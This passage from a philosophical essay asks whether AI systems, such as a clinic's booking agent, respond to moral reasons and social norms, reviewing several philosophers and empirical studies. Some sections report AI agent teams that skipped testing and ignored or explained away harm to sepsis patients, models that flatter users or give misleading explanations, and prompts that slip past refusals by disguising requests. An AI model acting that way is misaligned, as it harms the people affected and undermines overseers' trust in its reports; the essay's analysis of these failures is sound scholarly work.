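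Even an agent that responds well to reasons overall may be unable to recognise a particular one. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot see this about yours. He seems to meet the moderate definition, yet it would be unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he was unable to recognise. The problem would remain if Tony were blind to pain in general but alert to every other kind of reason, so it does not depend on whether someone could see that Jessica's pain matters without being able to see that yours does. Todd and Tognazzini finally suggest that the agent must be able to recognise the very reason that counted against what it did. Suppose the booking system detects every patient's decline except when the patient writes in a certain dialect, and Maria writes in it. Its excellent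 record with other people does not show that it could have responded to her.

The imaginary interview also has a weakness. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* draws on studies in which autistic participants reasoned well about unreal situations that the experimenter had spelled out, but less well when they had to supply the situation themselves. In one study, 44% of the autistic participants who had passed the spelled-out questions also passed a standard test of predicting what someone with a false belief will do, compared with 76% of the control group. The paper argues that some people could therefore meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions and still not be responsible for some of their actions. That is a large conclusion to draw from such tests, but the point about interviews doesn't depend on it. An interviewer who asks what should happen if Maria has got worse has already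 picked out the fact that matters, whereas someone reading Maria's actual message, which may be long and mostly about parking, has to find that fact unaided.

### Making the mechanism one's own

A manipulator could make someone respond well to reasons, so Fischer and Ravizza add that the mechanism must be the agent's own. Cyr summarises three conditions for this in *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?*. The agent must see herself as someone whose actions have effects in the world. She must accept that she is a fair target of resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes because of how she acts. She must also base this view of herself on appropriate evidence.

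Fischer thinks people normally acquire these beliefs through moral education. He calls the account "subjective", because it depends on how agents see themselves, and "historical", because it depends on how they came to be as they are. Two systems could therefore give identical answers in every row of the table even if only one of them owned its mechanism.

The booking system could easily write that its decisions affect patients and that Maria may fairly blame it. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes what it writes, but even if it does, the condition about evidence is hard to meet. The system would have to see itself this way because of what happened when it moved people's appointments, not just because its developers trained it to produce such sentences. Children are also told that they are to blame before they understand why, so being taught doesn't in itself disqualify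 the system. But a child later finds out that what she does hurts people and that they mind. A model that stays the same from one patient to the next learns nothing lasting from Maria's anger. A system with a long memory of its own decisions would have a better claim to meet the condition.

It is also unclear whether the mechanism is the language model alone or the model together with the clinic's instructions and the software that carries out the model's commands. If the manager rewrites the policy after Maria complains, and the system then treats the next patient better, the clinic has responded to a reason, but the system has only received new instructions.

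### Moral reasons and the form of life

Fischer and Ravizza were writing about people, and their tests may not apply to machines. Graff, in *Decision-makers without Reasons*, a doctoral thesis of March 2026, argues that AI systems can respond to moral reasons only to a very limited extent. One argument is that they have no moral reasons to respond to, which is a stronger claim than saying they overlook reasons they have. On this view, the booking system has no moral reason not to move a sick woman's appointment, although the clinic may have one.

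Graff finds that none of the main accounts of reasons convincingly answers whether an AI system can have them, and proposes an account inspired by Ludwig Wittgenstein. On this account, current and foreseeable AI systems have no moral reasons because they don't share our "form of life", Wittgenstein's term for the background of common activities and reactions that lets people make sense to one another. According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, human beings can make moral choices because they belong to a moral community, whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible, but AI systems are not fully part of that community.

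The argument depends heavily on what "fully" means. Language models learn from what people have written, and people correct them and complain to them. If belonging to the community is a matter of degree, having moral reasons might be as well, and the argument would show only that machines have them to a small degree. If belonging is all or nothing, we need to know which missing element excludes machines. Already being held fully responsible can't be a requirement for joining, because then no child could join. Adults bring children into the community by treating them as responsible slightly before they are, and nothing in the argument as it stands explains why people couldn't do the same with a machine.

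The conclusion would also be compatible with much of what Maria wants. Her decline is a reason for the clinic to give her back the slot, and one can respond to reasons that bear on someone else's decision, as a financial adviser does when she recommends a pension because her client has children. The booking system could respond to the clinic's reasons in the same way without having moral reasons of its own. It would then make little sense to say that the system had wronged Maria, however badly it treated her.

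### Seeing what matters

In another argument, Graff (2024) grants for the sake of argument that a machine without moral reasons might reliably do what is right, but argues that this would take moral sensitivity, the skill of recognising which features of a situation are morally relevant and how. The idea goes back to Aristotle. Modern philosophers in his tradition hold that no set of rules could capture this skill, and compare it to playing jazz or translating a text. They also consider it partly a kind of perception, since a good person often just sees what the situation calls for.

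Whether a healthcare robot should alert a patient's family depends on whether the patient can decide for himself, and on whether his relatives are overbearing and in what way. A rule that the robot should tell them if they are appropriately concerned doesn't solve the problem, because the robot would still have to judge their concern, which people show through their tone of voice, how often they visit and countless other things. This seems a strong argument against systems that apply fixed rules.

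Graff worries that systems that learn from examples will draw the wrong lesson, because they lack the shared background that lets a human learner see what an example is meant to show. A good record would not remove this worry, since the system may have done the right thing so far by luck. Combining learning with rules doesn't help much either. If the rules constrain what the system has learned, they will sometimes leave out something important, and if the system can override the rules, its reliability is again in question.

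A language model with a booking policy in its instructions is a combination of this kind. But Graff's argument best fits a machine that generalises from a collection of moral examples, and a language model is trained differently. It learns from a vast amount of writing in which people accuse each other, make excuses and argue about what mattered. Learning from this writing is very different from living among people, but the writing contains a great deal of information about which lessons people draw from which cases. Whether this is enough is an empirical question, and tests of moral reasoning provide some evidence. The philosophical argument gives good grounds to expect mistakes in unusual cases, but it doesn't show that a system trained this way cannot acquire the skill.

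Graff also accepts that machines might behave reliably well in a restricted domain, such as distributing medical resources in a given hospital, and has since designed a formal model of moral reasoning for such systems. The clinic's bookings seem to be such a domain, at least while the system receives only a diagnosis and a score for each patient. They seem less restricted when Maria writes that she can't come next week because her sister, who drives her, will be away, and that she would rather her husband didn't know about the appointment. To be properly responsive to her, the system would need some of the wider skill.

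### Can reasons explain what a system did?

A system that reliably does what the reasons favour may still not be acting for those reasons. Graff disagrees with Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) about whether we can ever say that it is. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues argue that AI systems should give reasons for their recommendations. Their example is Herbert, a human resources manager who uses a program to rank job applicants. He has good but not conclusive grounds for keeping an applicant called April in the running, but the program leaves her out of its top three. If he follows the program only when it agrees with him, it is useless. If he defers to it without knowing why it disagrees, he doesn't know whether he is helping or harming his company, and it is hard to hold him responsible for the result. He could sometimes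 rely on whichever of them has been right more often, but for many decisions nobody knows which that is.

A reason would let Herbert find the source of the disagreement. Baum and colleagues distinguish disagreements of fact from disagreements of relation. If the program ranked April low because she has less work experience than the others, and Herbert thought she had more, he can check her experience. If he also thought she had less, but the program gives experience more weight than he does, he has to consider how much it should count for this job.

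For this to work, the program must have motivating reasons. Baum and colleagues propose a "functional" picture, on which a motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining the output. The system need not be aware of this information, which may be false, as Othello's was. They admit that a neural network's processing may be too complex for anyone to follow, but people's explanations of each other are also simplifications. They think that tools such as LIME, the method in the example of Steve's loan, could provide the information users need to identify a program's reasons. If LIME shows that a program labelled a picture "wolf" because of the snow in the background, the user can identify the program's reason and see that it is a bad one.

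Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies that neither of the main families of theories about motivating reasons supports this. One family identifies motivating reasons through an agent's causal or dispositional states. But to act for a reason is to take something to count in favour of what one does, and it is unclear how an opaque model's states could amount to that. The other family holds that a reason explanation shows a decision in a good light from the decider's own point of view. Whoever gives the explanation must then be able to answer further questions about why the decider thought this worth doing, which assumes that the decider has recognisable concerns and beliefs. A wolf detector has none, so talk of its reasons may raise false expectations and lead people to rely on it too much.

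Herbert could perhaps ignore this dispute at first. He needs to know that work experience drove the ranking, and that information will help him whether he calls it a reason or a cause. The dispute matters when he asks why experience should count so much in a job that nobody has done before. A colleague who had ranked April low on that basis could give an answer, even a foolish one, but a chart of the program's most influential inputs doesn't contain one. Graff seems right that the word "reason" implies an answer that such a program cannot give.

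Language models are harder to place. Herbert could ask one the same question and get several sensible paragraphs in reply. On the interpretative theories, it then matters whether those paragraphs are accurate and whether anything behind them deserves to be called a concern or a belief. The argument about opaque classifiers doesn't settle this. Experiments that compare models' stated reasons with what drove their decisions are more relevant. The causal theories also leave open the possibility that a model could take something as a reason. If a system gave weight to urgency in many different decisions, and stopped doing so when it learned that a record was wrong, it would have many of the dispositions of someone who takes urgency to be a reason. Graff finds it unclear how such states could amount to taking something as a reason, but this is not an argument that they couldn't.

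### Does it take consciousness?

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agency doesn't require feeling, which many people would say is what the machine lacks. Semler imagines a robot with every sophisticated capacity we like except consciousness, so that there is nothing it is like to be the robot. He asks whether this robot would have to lack any of four things that moral agents need: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

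Action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, but these need not feel like anything. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and she acts on this belief when she takes her passport to Zurich, without any experience of believing it. Similarly, the robot wouldn't know what pain feels like, but it could still have a concept of pain. It could know that people in pain want it to stop, how pain affects what they do, and that it is wrong to cause it. Semler thinks this would be enough for the robot to know its obligations.

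Responsiveness to moral reasons, on this account, means noticing the morally relevant features of a situation, treating them as reasons, and being able to change one's decision accordingly. Suppose Aleks can get home faster by a path on which he would injure a bystander. He might notice the bystander, and even see that the injury would matter morally, without counting it against taking that path. Someone else might know that causing pain is wrong but fail to notice it because they are bad at reading faces. Semler calls the capacity to change one's decision "regulative control", though it is closer to Fischer and Ravizza's reactivity than to what Fischer means by that phrase.

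Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent must feel the pull of reasons. Semler replies that people sometimes decide without any such feeling, and sometimes have to decide against their feelings because those feelings favour their own interests. If we learned that a woman had made a series of sensitive moral decisions without emotion, we would not conclude that she was unresponsive to reasons. Raffaele Rodogno compares an agent without moral emotions to a blind person with a device that detects the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She can make many inferences about colours but, he argues, never quite grasps the concept of red. Semler answers that she may still have the concept even if she misses some of what sighted people know. She can learn, for instance, that blue makes people calm.

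Understanding requires more than responsiveness, since someone could weigh reasons correctly by following a moral rulebook they didn't understand. Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's list of what people can do when they understand why an act is wrong: follow someone else's explanation, explain it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, and do the same in similar cases. None of these abilities seems to require feeling.

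Semler's case is weakest where it relies on the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly as a human does but has no consciousness. The zombie is supposed to show that a being can have moral concepts without feeling, because it would use them just as we do. But people who think consciousness is necessary will deny that the zombie has moral concepts, and Véliz does deny that zombies are moral agents. It is more effective to ask these critics what feeling would contribute, given that the zombie notices, weighs and does everything a good person would. They need to answer this, and the reply that "it wouldn't really care" may only restate their view.

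Semler argues about what is possible and does not claim that any existing system qualifies. The argument also doesn't answer Graff, whose case doesn't rest on consciousness. The first part of Semler's account of responsiveness is noticing what is morally relevant, which is close to the sensitivity that Graff thinks machines lack.

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, asks for less than either of them. In his view, behaviour is action if it has two kinds of explanation, one from physical causes and one from reasons the agent gives for it. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only the first kind, while holding your breath to stop the hiccups has both. Hooker imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When he asks why, it says that its joints are beginning to rust and that water would make this worse. When he asks how it knows, it says that its mechanic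 found the rust at a checkup and advised it to avoid water until it had a rustproof coating. If he can routinely have conversations like this with the robot, he can reasonably regard it as an agent, even if he could also predict everything it does from its program.

Hooker combines this with a demanding view, derived from Kant, of what makes reasons coherent. Someone who lies for convenience must suppose that everyone with the same reason may lie, but then nobody would believe the lie. He concludes that unethical behaviour has no coherent rationale and is not action at all. This is hard to accept, because a mugger seems to act for an intelligible reason, and we want to hold him to account for the mugging.

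One can accept the test without this conclusion, but the test needs strengthening. A plausible explanation may fit the robot's behaviour and still be false. For example, a faulty sensor might keep the robot away from the sink, and the robot might mention rust because people tend to accept such remarks. Hooker requires that it be reasonable to attribute the reasons to the machine, and his example suggests how to check. The mechanic can apply the coating. If the robot then washes the dishes, the explanation about rust gains support. If it gives a new excuse every evening, a reasonable owner will stop believing it. Applied with care, Hooker's test therefore raises again Fischer and Ravizza's question of what the agent would do if the reasons changed.

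### What language models already show

*Against Coercion* argues that current language models pass a test of this kind. Their developers want them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. If a friend asks for your opinion of his mediocre novel, you can't be both a perfectly honest critic and an entirely helpful friend, so you look for a compromise. The paper argues that no fixed algorithm could find such a compromise for every user, so a model that does must be keeping track of people's reasons. It suggests that a model able to respond to other people's reasons may also be able to respond to its own.

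The paper does not conclude that these models are full agents. Full agency would also require self-preservation, the ability to initiate action, psychological continuity over time and a stable personality, which current models have only in part, according to the paper. It suggests that models can analyse reasons so well, yet initiate nothing themselves, because they developed in an environment made of text, with no food to find or predators to avoid.

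But *Against Coercion* holds that weak reasons-responsiveness is sufficient. It takes its definition from the page where Fischer and Ravizza introduce the weak version, which they later reject as a standard for responsibility. The erratic booking system meets that standard, and so does the shoplifter whom only a teenager with a novel could stop. Weak responsiveness might be enough as one ingredient of a thinner kind of agency, but it can't support the claim that a system can justify itself to Maria. The paper's evidence may meet a stronger standard than the one it applies, because a model that sensibly balanced honesty against kindness in thousands of different conversations would show the pattern that regular receptivity requires.

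It is less certain that a system that can identify other people's reasons also acts on reasons of its own. A salesman can be very good at working out what matters to his customers, yet use that knowledge only to make sales. Likewise, a model could predict that Maria will mention her worsening condition, and even which reply she would find fair, without giving her condition any weight in its decision.

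### Reasons and their correlates

Probably the most common objection to machine responsiveness is that a system may track features that usually accompany the reasons and not the reasons themselves. The wolf detector, for example, tracks snow. A hiring program that seems to respond to ability may instead respond to an applicant's university, hobbies or postcode, which Baum and colleagues mention among the ways bias gets into such systems. Suppose that in the clinic's old records the urgent patients nearly always had a letter from their family doctor, and the booking system has learned to put patients with letters first. It would get the first three rows of the table right, as long as letters arrived whenever patients got worse. Fischer and Ravizza's definitions would still exclude it, because it never recognises urgency as a reason, but somebody who only watched its decisions could easily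 miss this.

Relying on a correlate doesn't by itself mean that the system fails, because people rely on correlates too. A triage nurse can't perceive urgency directly, so she goes by pallor, sweating and what the patient tells her. Semler allows that an agent might identify pain through the brain activity that accompanies it, and thinks it matters whether the agent gets the information, not how.

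The nurse, however, takes pallor as evidence of illness, and illness as the reason to see someone first. When she learns that a certain man has always been pale, she disregards his pallor but not other people's. The booking system doesn't treat the letter as evidence of anything else, so it has no basis for disregarding a particular letter.

Some people are more like the booking system. An employer may sincerely believe that he chooses the most capable applicants when he in fact chooses those who share his accent. If someone shows him the figures and he finds new grounds for the same choices, the objection applies to him as much as to the machine. We would conclude that he wasn't responding to ability when he hired these people, but not that he is incapable of responding to reasons, just as Tony's blindness to one person's pain doesn't show that he can't recognise anybody's. We should judge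 a language model the same way. If it relied on letters in the clinic, that would be a serious criticism of those decisions, but it wouldn't show that the model tracks mere correlates everywhere. The objection has to be established case by case, so it can't serve as a general proof that machines are unresponsive to reasons.

Several kinds of behaviour would help to separate the two:

- **The sign and the reason come apart.** Maria is very ill but has no letter, or the other patient has a letter about a mild rash. A system that tracks urgency will put the sicker person first both times.
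- **The sign loses its value.** The manager mentions that one local doctor writes a letter for everybody. The system should then discount that doctor's letters and no others.
- **The reason turns up in an unfamiliar form.** A neighbour rings to say that Maria can no longer get up the stairs. Nothing in the old records looks like this, but it bears on her urgency in the same way.
- **The decision is a different one.** If Maria's urgency is a reason to keep her slot, it is also a reason for someone to phone her today. A system that has merely learned to sort a waiting list may not make the connection.

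No finite number of such tests could rule out every correlate, since the system might be tracking something subtler that happened to fit them all. This is Graff's point that a good record may be luck. The same is true of the nurse in principle, but we are entitled to stop suspecting her after a handful of cases because she has a body like ours, grew up among people and learned her concepts in roughly the way we did. We have no such grounds for expecting a machine's good behaviour to continue in new cases. The appeal to a shared form of life therefore has force as a point about evidence. It explains why we should test a machine more widely than a person, and perhaps look inside it as well, before we believe that it responds to reasons, but not why a machine that passed would still be unresponsive.

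For language models, the most troublesome correlate is approval. Developers train them partly on people's ratings, and people mostly approve of answers that respect the reasons. A model that tracked what its users would like to hear could therefore do well on all four of these tests. To detect this, we need cases where approval and reasons conflict. Suppose the manager is annoyed with Maria for her rude messages and tells the system that her condition needn't be taken into account. If the system is responding to urgency, it should still say that she comes first. If it agrees with the manager, and would have agreed with Maria had she been the one asking, then urgency was probably never its reason. Children also begin by seeking approval, and most adults never entirely stop, so a system can be swayed by approval to some extent and still respond to reasons. With social norms, the test is harder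 to run because what other people expect and demand is part of the reason itself.

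## Responsiveness to social norms

Maria's illness is a reason to see her soon, whatever anyone expects of the clinic. Reasons based on social norms do depend on such expectations. You have a good reason to stand at the back of a queue when other people are queuing and would object if you pushed in, but a much weaker one when everybody is crowding round the counter. A machine that responds to norms would therefore have to respond to what people expect of one another.

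### What a social norm is

Suppose Maria's clinic shares a scanner with three others, and each clinic's booking agent can mark a request as urgent. The clinics have no written definition of "urgent", but they have come to reserve it for patients who can't wait a week, and they complain when one of them uses it for a sore knee. Any clinic could get its scans sooner by exaggerating, but if they all did, the mark would mean nothing and the sickest patients would wait longer.

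The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, calls such situations mixed-motive games, because the players' interests conflict although all could gain by cooperating. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In her version, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

On Bicchieri's definition, a rule for situations of this kind is a social norm in a population if enough of its members meet two conditions:

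- They know that the rule exists and applies to the situation.
- They prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough other people follow it and that enough other people expect them to follow it.

A belief about what others do is an empirical expectation, and a belief about what others demand is a normative expectation. For some people, these two expectations are enough to follow a norm, because they accept the demand as legitimate. Others follow the norm only if they also think somebody might punish or reward them. Bicchieri counts both groups as following it.

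A norm changes what people want. A selfish player would most like to be the only defector and collect 4. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation would rather have 3 each, but may still prefer to defect if the other player is going to. Two such players both want to do whatever the other does, so their conflict becomes a coordination problem. If either stops expecting the other to cooperate, that player will prefer to defect, as in the original game.

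People need not be aware of these beliefs and preferences to follow a norm. Bicchieri offers the definition as a reconstruction and thinks that people follow many norms automatically. Their beliefs and preferences may become apparent only when something disrupts them. A man who tells the truth out of habit might realise that everyone around him lies, and find that he is ready to lie too. It would therefore be unfair to require a machine to deliberate consciously about a norm before we say that it follows one.

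The definition excludes several things that resemble social norms. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but this is only a shared habit, because they would do it whatever their neighbours did. Laws and written policies carry formal sanctions, whereas people enforce social norms informally or not at all. The booking system can therefore obey the clinic's written policy without following a social norm. Someone who would never exaggerate a patient's urgency, even if every other clinic did, is following her own moral rule.

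A norm can also exist where nobody visibly complies with it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people, mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed a favour. An observer who recorded only their behaviour would see no one returning favours, although the norm of returning them explains why the Ik worked at night.

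### Four relations to a norm

An agent can stand in at least four relations to the norm about urgent scans:

- It can predict the norm. If someone asks whether the other clinics would object to an urgent mark for a sore knee, it correctly answers that they would.
- It can conform to the norm, for whatever reason. Perhaps its software doesn't let it use the mark at all.
- The norm can guide it. It withholds the mark from the patient with the sore knee because the clinics expect this of one another, and a change in what they expect could change what it does.
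- It can enforce or revise the norm with others. It queries another clinic's doubtful request, accepts queries about its own, and suggests that sudden loss of vision should always count as urgent.

The argument about artificial agents requires them to be responsive to social norms, which means at least being guided by those norms. Predicting norms is not enough, since a confidence trickster predicts them extremely well and uses the predictions to cheat. Nor is it enough to produce the result a norm calls for, as a locked gate does when it keeps people out of a private garden without any understanding of privacy.

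These relations usually develop together in humans. According to *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020), people tend from an early age to identify, adopt and enforce the norms of their communities. If a child can say that staring is rude, we can fairly assume that she sometimes stops herself from staring, but for a machine we need separate evidence of each relation.

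### Predicting what people find appropriate

There is very good evidence that language models can predict social norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had 555 people in the United States rate how appropriate these were from 0 to 9. Each person rated 50 scenarios, and each scenario received about 40 ratings. The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, to estimate the average American rating for each scenario five times, and averaged its answers.

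GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the human averages. They were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any of the 555 people. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers, the only ratings people could give, GPT-4.5 was still more accurate than 553 of the 555. A second study repeated the test on three later models. With rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed 98.7% of the people, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

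The comparison somewhat favours the models. They were predicting an average, while the people were giving their own opinions, so a person who disagreed with the majority counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people judge whether behaviour is appropriate, they are largely reporting what they believe the shared standard to be. But people's own views can differ a great deal from their beliefs about the shared standard. Bicchieri cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s, all of whom said they would rent a flat to an unmarried couple, although they estimated that only half of other landlords would. A fairer comparison would ask people to predict the average too, but it isn't obvious whether that would favour the people or the models.

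The models' errors were systematic. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, whereas people rated it at 6.43, probably because they were thinking of hymn books and scripture. It rated mumbling at the movies at 1.27, against a human average of 4.00. The word "mumbling" sounds negative, but speaking that way is considerate in a cinema. All four models underrated mumbling at the movies and overrated kissing there, compared with people's ratings. The correlations between models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so taking a vote among several models would leave many of the errors in place.

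Models did much worse when three members of the same team later looked beyond the United States. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios. They asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate the average ratings in each society. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. For the typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and actual ratings across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33.

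The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences over behaviour they find vulgar. Prompts in the local language helped only a little. None of the models detected the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had filled in the same Arabic questionnaire. The survey relied on convenience samples, and about 70% of respondents were students, but Eriksson and colleagues found that asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its estimates. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were closest, or in one case second closest, to those they gave for the United States.

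On Bicchieri's definition, a norm always belongs to a particular population, so a system that blurs populations together will often be wrong about what the people it deals with expect. Even the excellent American results show only that the models can predict, because all they had to do in these scenarios was supply a number. That number measures what people approve of, which is only part of a norm. It doesn't show whether people act accordingly, or whether they would continue if others stopped.

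### Which norms apply to a machine

There is a further gap between these ratings and the norms for an AI system, because the ratings were about people. Norms between people already depend heavily on their relationship. Reinecke, Earp and three co-authors describe relationships by how far people expect them to serve four functions: care, hierarchy, transaction and mating. Care means helping someone because they need it, without keeping count, and transaction means fair exchange. Americans expect a lot of care and little hierarchy or transaction between siblings, but less care and more of the other two between a boss and an employee. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) adds the example of parents and young children, whose relationship combines strong care with authority, so they owe each other very different things.

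These profiles predict moral judgments. People think it is worse to refuse a reasonable order in relationships where they expect hierarchy, and worse to neglect someone's emotional needs in relationships where they expect care. But the profiles may not carry over to a machine in the same role. If an AI companion has no needs, it is unclear what caring for it would involve, and a company is also involved in every exchange with it.

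Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, asked 432 American adults to imagine the world in ten years and judge seven kinds of relationship, including colleagues, teacher and student, and close friends. Some participants read about two humans, and others about a human and a superintelligent AI. People often rejected care and romance with an AI even where they endorsed them between humans. They also wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship, including that of a student with an AI teacher, whom they thought should be equals. Some judgments were the same for both groups. Romance between teacher and student, for example, was as unwelcome with an AI as with a human. Reinecke and colleagues call the findings preliminary, and people's expectations of an imaginary superintelligence may change once they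 deal with a real one.

People also seem to apply special norms to AI systems that act on their behalf. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used two games from economics. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how to divide some money and the other must accept the division. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. People thought a language model dividing the money for someone should be neither stingy nor too generous. They did not object to a model that, as the second player, refused unfair offers.

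A human receptionist who felt sorry for Maria might give her a slot at the end of the day. The booking system could learn from novels that decent receptionists do this, and still be wrong about whether patients and staff want software to be generous with the clinic's time. To be guided by the norms that apply to it, a system has to learn what people expect of systems like it, and most of the text it was trained on is about human beings.

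### Norms in teams of agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams, where each has to rely on what the others will do. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases while costing no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so no program could meet both targets, and the agents had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending.

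Each team had a project manager and eight coders, who each wrote one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for two of the other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. The ranking was different on a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps between 12 and 17.

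The researchers had another model read the transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they less often discovered that it was missing sick patients. When they did, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Psychologists who study bystanders in emergencies call this diffusion of responsibility. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovering and trying to fix the problem together accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 after the researchers controlled for these behaviours. In the news task, the link was clear for only one model.

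Teams often did worse than the single agent even when the agents could talk in a group chat or review one another's work, including when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system was no more reliable. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements. The document seems to have worked differently, by making everyone more cautious, since it barely changed how often the agents tested the program or found harm.

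The coders did follow a norm that is usually sensible, which is to do your own job and leave other people's files alone. As Srinivasan and colleagues point out, agents that go beyond their assigned tasks can also cause harm. But no one on the teams thought that they in particular were expected to look after the safety of the whole.

Naming a safety lead changes what others expect of one agent, and that agent's conduct changes too. From outside, this would look the same whether the agent was guided by a norm or following an instruction. The coders who were told that they were all responsible also had an instruction, and it helped much less, which fits the idea that expectations matter more when they fall on one agent. But those coders also had their own parts of the program to finish, while the lead's job was safety. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. The disappointing reviews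 suggest that the agents were not yet good at enforcing a standard on each other, at least in these tasks and for this one family of models.

### Sarma's argument against optimised systems

Sarma argues that no experiment of this kind could reveal norm-responsiveness in a current language model, because the way developers build these models prevents them from having it. Sarma first distinguishes rules from norms. A rule forbids a particular output, and a programmer can write it down. A norm, such as the one against asserting things without evidence, covers situations nobody has foreseen, and no finite list of rules can replace it.

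According to Sarma, a system needs two things to be governed by norms. First, it must treat some boundaries as impermissible to cross, rather than as carrying a penalty that other gains could outweigh. Sarma calls this incommensurability, because crossing such a boundary can't be traded off against anything else. Second, it needs an interrupt that stops it when it is about to cross one. For example, a pilot whose instruments contradict each other in a storm stops relying on them because carrying on would be unacceptable, not because she has calculated that pausing would score slightly better.

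Sarma holds that this interrupt can't itself be reasoning. Any physical system will sometimes go wrong under load. If the checker works by inference, it depends on the same capacity that may be failing, so it would need a second checker, and then a third. Only a direct alarm ends this regress, much as pain makes you pull your hand off a stove before you think about it.

Sarma thinks that a model trained towards a single score will break a norm whenever doing so raises the score. If accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user is usually worth 10, the system will still give up accuracy when an inaccurate answer would earn 101 points for pleasing the user. Sarma also thinks that such a system cannot stop, because it always produces the highest-scoring output, and a refusal is just another output with a score. Sarma considers flattery, invented facts and misleading explanations predictable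 results of this training.

On this view, the proposed remedies fail for the same reason. Training a model to refuse harmful requests only adds weight to refusing, so clever prompts can overcome it. Training a model on written principles makes those principles part of the score. When a separate filter blocks certain outputs, outsiders are managing the system, and the need for the filter confirms that the system has no boundaries of its own.

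Sarma also responds to the objection that a system is an agent if it behaves just like one, replying that a recording and a witness can produce the same sentence, but only the witness is obliged to tell the truth. Sarma argues that greater scale won't help, because the problem is a contradiction in the design, not a lack of complexity. Systems that combine an optimised core with other components are different, and Sarma leaves open, for each design, whether such a component would count as a genuine interrupt.

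### From how a system learned to how it decides

The weak point is the inference from how a model is trained to how it makes decisions. During training, the score guides changes to the model's billions of numbers. After training, the program that produced the score normally plays no part. The finished model calculates how likely each possible next token is, and other software picks one, often with some randomness. The model may have learned to estimate what people would reward and to aim for that, but the use of a score in training doesn't establish that it did.

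In the scanner example, let *b* be what a clinic would gain from an urgent mark, and let *a* be 1 if the mark would be dishonest and 0 if it would be honest. One possible system uses the mark whenever *b* is greater than 60 × *a*, so it is dishonest only when the gain exceeds 60. Another uses the mark only when *a* is 0 and there is something to gain, however large *b* is. If no gain in training was ever above 50, the two systems would behave identically and receive the same score, so the score could not show which system training had produced. To find out, you could offer the system a gain of 1,000 for a dishonest mark.

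One of Sarma's replies supports this objection. Critics point out that evolution also optimises for one thing, reproductive success, yet it produced beings who follow norms. Sarma answers that evolution made creatures that carry out adaptations, which work by their own logic instead of calculating fitness from moment to moment. But something similar could be true of a trained network. Sarma would have to show that gradient descent, unlike natural selection, passes its goal on to the network it trains, and describing the training method can't show that.

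Sarma could say that choosing the most probable token is a kind of maximising, but only in the sense that almost any decision, including the pilot's decision to stop, can be described as picking the option with the highest score. Sarma makes this point against neuroscientists who describe all behaviour as minimising a quantity called free energy. If any behaviour can be described as optimisation, then describing a refusal as the highest-scoring output doesn't show that a large enough gain elsewhere would have reversed it.

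Clever prompts that get past a model's refusals are better evidence, but they can succeed for different reasons. Sometimes the prompt may make compliance attractive enough to outweigh the boundary, as Sarma supposes. At other times it disguises the request so that the model doesn't recognise it. A bank clerk who hands over money to someone impersonating the manager has made a mistake, but we wouldn't infer that she would act dishonestly for a large enough reward. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by raising the stakes without disguising the request, and then disguising the request without raising the stakes.

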